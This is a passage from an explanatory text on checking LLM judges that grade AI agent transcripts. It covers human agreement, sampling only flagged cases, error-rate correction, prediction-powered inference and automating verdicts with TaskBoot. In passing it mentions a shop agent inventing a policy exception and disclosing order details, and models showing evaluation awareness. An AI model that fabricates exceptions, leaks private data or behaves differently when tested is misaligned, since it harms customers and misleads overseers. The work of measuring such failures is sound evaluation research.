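Without a count of the ambiguous cases, readers can't tell how much the rule raised the published figures. Reporting kappa with and without those cases would show the effect.

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on how the human scores were produced. Wu and colleagues averaged three experts' scores, which cancels some of each expert's quirks and tends to produce better agreement with the judge than a single expert's scores would. The experts had the same rubrics as the judge and practised on five turns beforehand. Ning and colleagues had one person label each trajectory, so we can't tell from their study how often two people would have agreed. A second model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, matched their original judge on about 96% of criteria, but two models can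 share the same errors.

These studies are good evidence that a judge can replace a person in checking a concrete criterion against an answer key, but weak evidence that it would notice a failure no criterion covers, such as the shop agent's invented exception.

### Labelling only the flagged transcripts

The choice of transcripts can also distort a comparison with people. To choose a judge for evaluation awareness, Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts already flagged for it. A judge that scored one quality per call matched people better than Petri's default judge, which scores every quality in a single call. This fits Liao and colleagues' finding that judges become less consistent when they check many rules at once.

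It makes sense to compare two judges on flagged transcripts, because a random sample might contain hardly any awareness. But flagged transcripts can't show how much awareness the flagging missed. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain 100 failures, and a judge catches 70 of them and raises 45 false alarms. People who label only the 115 flagged conversations will find 70 failures, all of which the judge caught. Its sensitivity will appear to be 100% when it is really 70%. A second judge that catches the other 30 failures will get no credit for them, because none are in the labelled set.

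To find the missed failures, people also have to label a random sample of the 885 conversations that the judge passed. In a sample of 100, they would expect to find about 3 failures, which suggests about 27 missed failures in all 885 and a sensitivity of 72%. But 3 is a small count, and the data would be compatible with any sensitivity from about 48% to 93%. Measuring a judge's missed failures costs much more than measuring its false alarms, so a developer with a small budget will usually know much less about the missed failures.

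### Correcting the failure rate

Once a developer has estimates of sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests can correct the failure rate. Let π be the true failure rate. The judge flags some real failures and some sound conversations, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

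Suppose the shop's judge, which flags 12% of conversations, has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is then 0.07/0.65, or 10.8%, slightly over the shop's limit. If specificity is 0.90 instead, most of the flags are false alarms, and the corrected rate is 0.02/0.60, or 3.3%. A five-point difference in specificity therefore changes whether the shop releases the agent.

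The shop therefore has to know specificity precisely. Suppose it measured sensitivity on 50 known failures and specificity on 200 sound conversations, then ran the judge on 1,000 new ones. The raw 12% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but the corrected 10.8% has a margin of about 5.6 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%. More than half of the variance in the corrected rate comes from the specificity estimate. With these numbers, labelling more sound conversations would narrow the range more than labelling more failures, even though the shop cares about the failures.

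The formula can also give impossible answers. With a specificity of 0.95 and a flagged rate of 4%, the corrected rate is negative. This can happen by chance when failures are rare, or because the judge has a lower false-alarm rate on the new conversations than on the labelled ones. The denominator is Youden's J, which is zero for a judge that guesses at random, so the formula is undefined for such a judge.

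The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled conversations and the new ones. If the judge flags 12% of conversations for each of two agents, but its specificity is 0.95 on the first agent and 0.90 on the second, the first actually fails about three times as often as the second, even though their raw rates are equal.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids borrowing error rates from an older set. It combines the judge's verdicts on every conversation with people's labels on a random sample of the same conversations:

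1. The judge reads all the conversations, and the developer records the share it flags.
2. People label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. Within the sample, the developer subtracts the judge's failure rate from the people's.
4. The developer adds this difference to the judge's rate for the whole set.

If F is the judge's rate on the whole set, and f and h are the judge's and the people's rates in the sample, the estimate is

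π = F + (h − f).

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 2,000 conversations, and people label a random sample of 200. In the sample, the judge flags 24 conversations and people find 22 failures, 15 of which the judge also flagged. People's failure rate in the sample is 1 percentage point lower than the judge's, and subtracting that from the judge's 12% gives an estimate of 11% for all 2,000 conversations. Even a badly biased judge doesn't bias this estimate, because the random sample measures the judge's bias.

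A bad judge does make the method less useful. Here the 200 human labels alone also give 11%, with a margin of 4.3 points, and adding the judge reduces the margin only to 4.0. A refined version gives the judge's contribution a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

π = h + λ × (F − f).

The best weight for this example, about 0.59, reduces the margin to 3.5 points. Without the judge, the shop would need about 300 human labels to get the same margin, so using the judge cuts the labelling by a third.

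### How much labelling can a judge save?

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, a short calculation shows why. Let r be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. When the judge has read a very large number of transcripts, the human labels needed fall to a share 1 − r² of what they would be without the judge. Now suppose an agent fails a share q of its tasks and the judge is wrong about an equal share of the transcripts. The most informative judge with that error rate catches every failure and makes all its mistakes as false alarms. For that judge,

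r² = (1 − 2q) / (2 × (1 − q)),

which is always below one half. For an agent that fails 10% of the time, r² is 0.44, so people still have to label 56% as many transcripts as before. If some of the judge's mistakes are missed failures, the saving is smaller.

The limit depends on accuracy on these transcripts rather than on general ability. A judge with the tool log and a good rubric can be right more often than the agent, even if both run on the same model. In the shop's example, the judge is wrong about 8% of conversations and the agent fails 11%, so the limit doesn't apply. Even so, the judge saves only a third of the labels. Dorner and colleagues also found savings smaller than the theoretical maximum in their experiments.

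The result is most discouraging for the newest agents, because as agents improve and fail less often, a judge has to become more accurate to stay as useful.

### Letting the judge decide some cases alone

A corrected rate describes an agent as a whole, but it doesn't show which conversations a person needs to review. To identify those, Gan and colleagues have a judge score how likely each trajectory is to be a success. The system marks trajectories that score below a lower threshold as failures and those above an upper threshold as successes, and people review the rest. The aim is to automate as many verdicts as possible while keeping the share of wrong ones within a set limit, such as 10%, with 95% confidence.

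Setting the thresholds requires trajectories with known outcomes. In agent tests these trajectories are rarely independent, though the usual statistics assume they are. Several agents, or several runs of one agent, attempt the same task, and they tend to succeed or fail together because much of the difficulty comes from the task. The formula for a jury's effective votes applies here too, with attempts at the same task replacing judges and the correlation between their outcomes replacing the correlation between judges' errors. The 520 attempts at 13 terminal tasks in one of Gan and colleagues' datasets carry about as much information as 30 independent attempts.

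Ignoring the correlation between runs of the same task can make a guarantee fail. On a set of web tasks where this correlation was 0.80, the standard method indicated that the judge could decide 98% of trajectories within a 20% error budget. When Gan and colleagues resampled whole tasks from the data, the errors exceeded that budget in 17.5% of the samples, although the method was supposed to limit this to 5%. The failure was clear on only one of seven datasets, and simulations designed to reproduce it did not. The result is a reason for caution when many runs share a few tasks, but it is weaker evidence against the standard method in other settings.

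TaskBoot draws many random samples of whole tasks, with repeats allowed, and measures the judge's error rate on each sample at 40 possible thresholds. It keeps a threshold only if the error rate stays within the allowed limit in nearly every sample. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, the method broke its guarantee in at most 1% of trials. The guarantee is only approximate, but methods with exact guarantees for grouped data allowed no automation on any of the seven datasets.

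The table shows the share of trajectories that each judge could decide with a 10% error budget.

| Judge | Web tasks | Tool-use conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge trained on similar tasks | 58.5% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7% | 0% |

If each review takes six minutes, the small judge would save about 59 hours of work per thousand web trajectories and 30 hours per thousand conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the web tasks but cost around 100 times as much per decision. The comparison on conversations is less reliable because Sonnet 5 gave a readable score on only 741 of the 1,280, and the analysis left out the rest. The small judge had also been trained on labelled examples from the same sources, unlike the larger models.

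All of these automated verdicts are verdicts of failure. At a 10% budget, Gan and colleagues could not certify any verdict of success on any dataset. A person would still have to read every trajectory that looked successful, and those are the important ones for a shop worried about invented exceptions and privacy breaches.

This also limits the savings for good agents. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and at least 90% of the automated rejections must be correct, the judge can reject at most about 11% of trajectories. The agents in the two main datasets succeeded 26% and 48% of the time, which left the judge many more failures to reject.

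Whether a judge's verdict counts as wrong depends on the labels. Experts labelled the web tasks, but the labels for the conversations came from τ²-bench's own database checks. A judge that rejected the shop conversation for disclosing order details would therefore be counted as wrong, because the database was correct. A shop that wanted to automate verdicts about conduct would have to repeat the exercise with labels for conduct.

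*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also automates more verdicts, by sending uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before the judge abstains. The share of wrong verdicts stayed within the target in every configuration tested. However, the guarantee on this share relies on the Clopper–Pearson bound, which failed on Gan and colleagues' web dataset, so the guarantee may not hold for repeated attempts at the same tasks.

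### When to check the judge again

A measured error rate is specific to the combination of agent, judge, rubric and test used. When one of these changes, some of the old labels may still be usable.

| Change | Can the developer reuse the human labels? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model or new prompt wording | Yes | Run the new judge on the labelled transcripts |
| New rubric | Only where the meaning of the verdict is the same | Have people label the affected rules again |
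| New target agent | No, for estimating error rates on its transcripts | Label a random sample of the new agent's transcripts |
| New kind of pressure | No, if it causes new kinds of failure | Label a sample from the new tests, including some that the judge passed |

Switching to a new judge is the change that takes the least work to check, because nobody has to label anything new. Providers can update a model without changing its name, so it makes sense to rerun the judge on the labelled set from time to time.

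It is difficult to predict how well a judge will transfer to new agents and new tests. Gan and colleagues trained a judge without any web data, and it could still decide 56% of the web trajectories, nearly as many as a judge trained with that data. When they left out the tool-use conversations instead, the share of those conversations the judge could decide fell from about 30% to 4.5%. In both cases, they needed labelled examples from the omitted domain to find out how well the judge transferred.

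A developer might avoid that cost by using the judge's most confident verdicts as labels for further training. Gan and colleagues tested this with verdicts certified by their method, and at most 4.1% of the labels were wrong. One round of training on the web tasks helped slightly. A second round cut the share of automated verdicts from 58.5% to 46.5%, although only 2.4% of its labels were wrong. The certified verdicts were all judgments of failure, and the researchers attribute the decline to this one-sided selection.

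Each time a developer changes the judge's prompt to fix its mistakes on a set of human-labelled transcripts, the judge's score on that set becomes a less reliable guide to how it will do on new transcripts. The developer should therefore set aside some labelled transcripts before revising the prompt and use them only for the final check.
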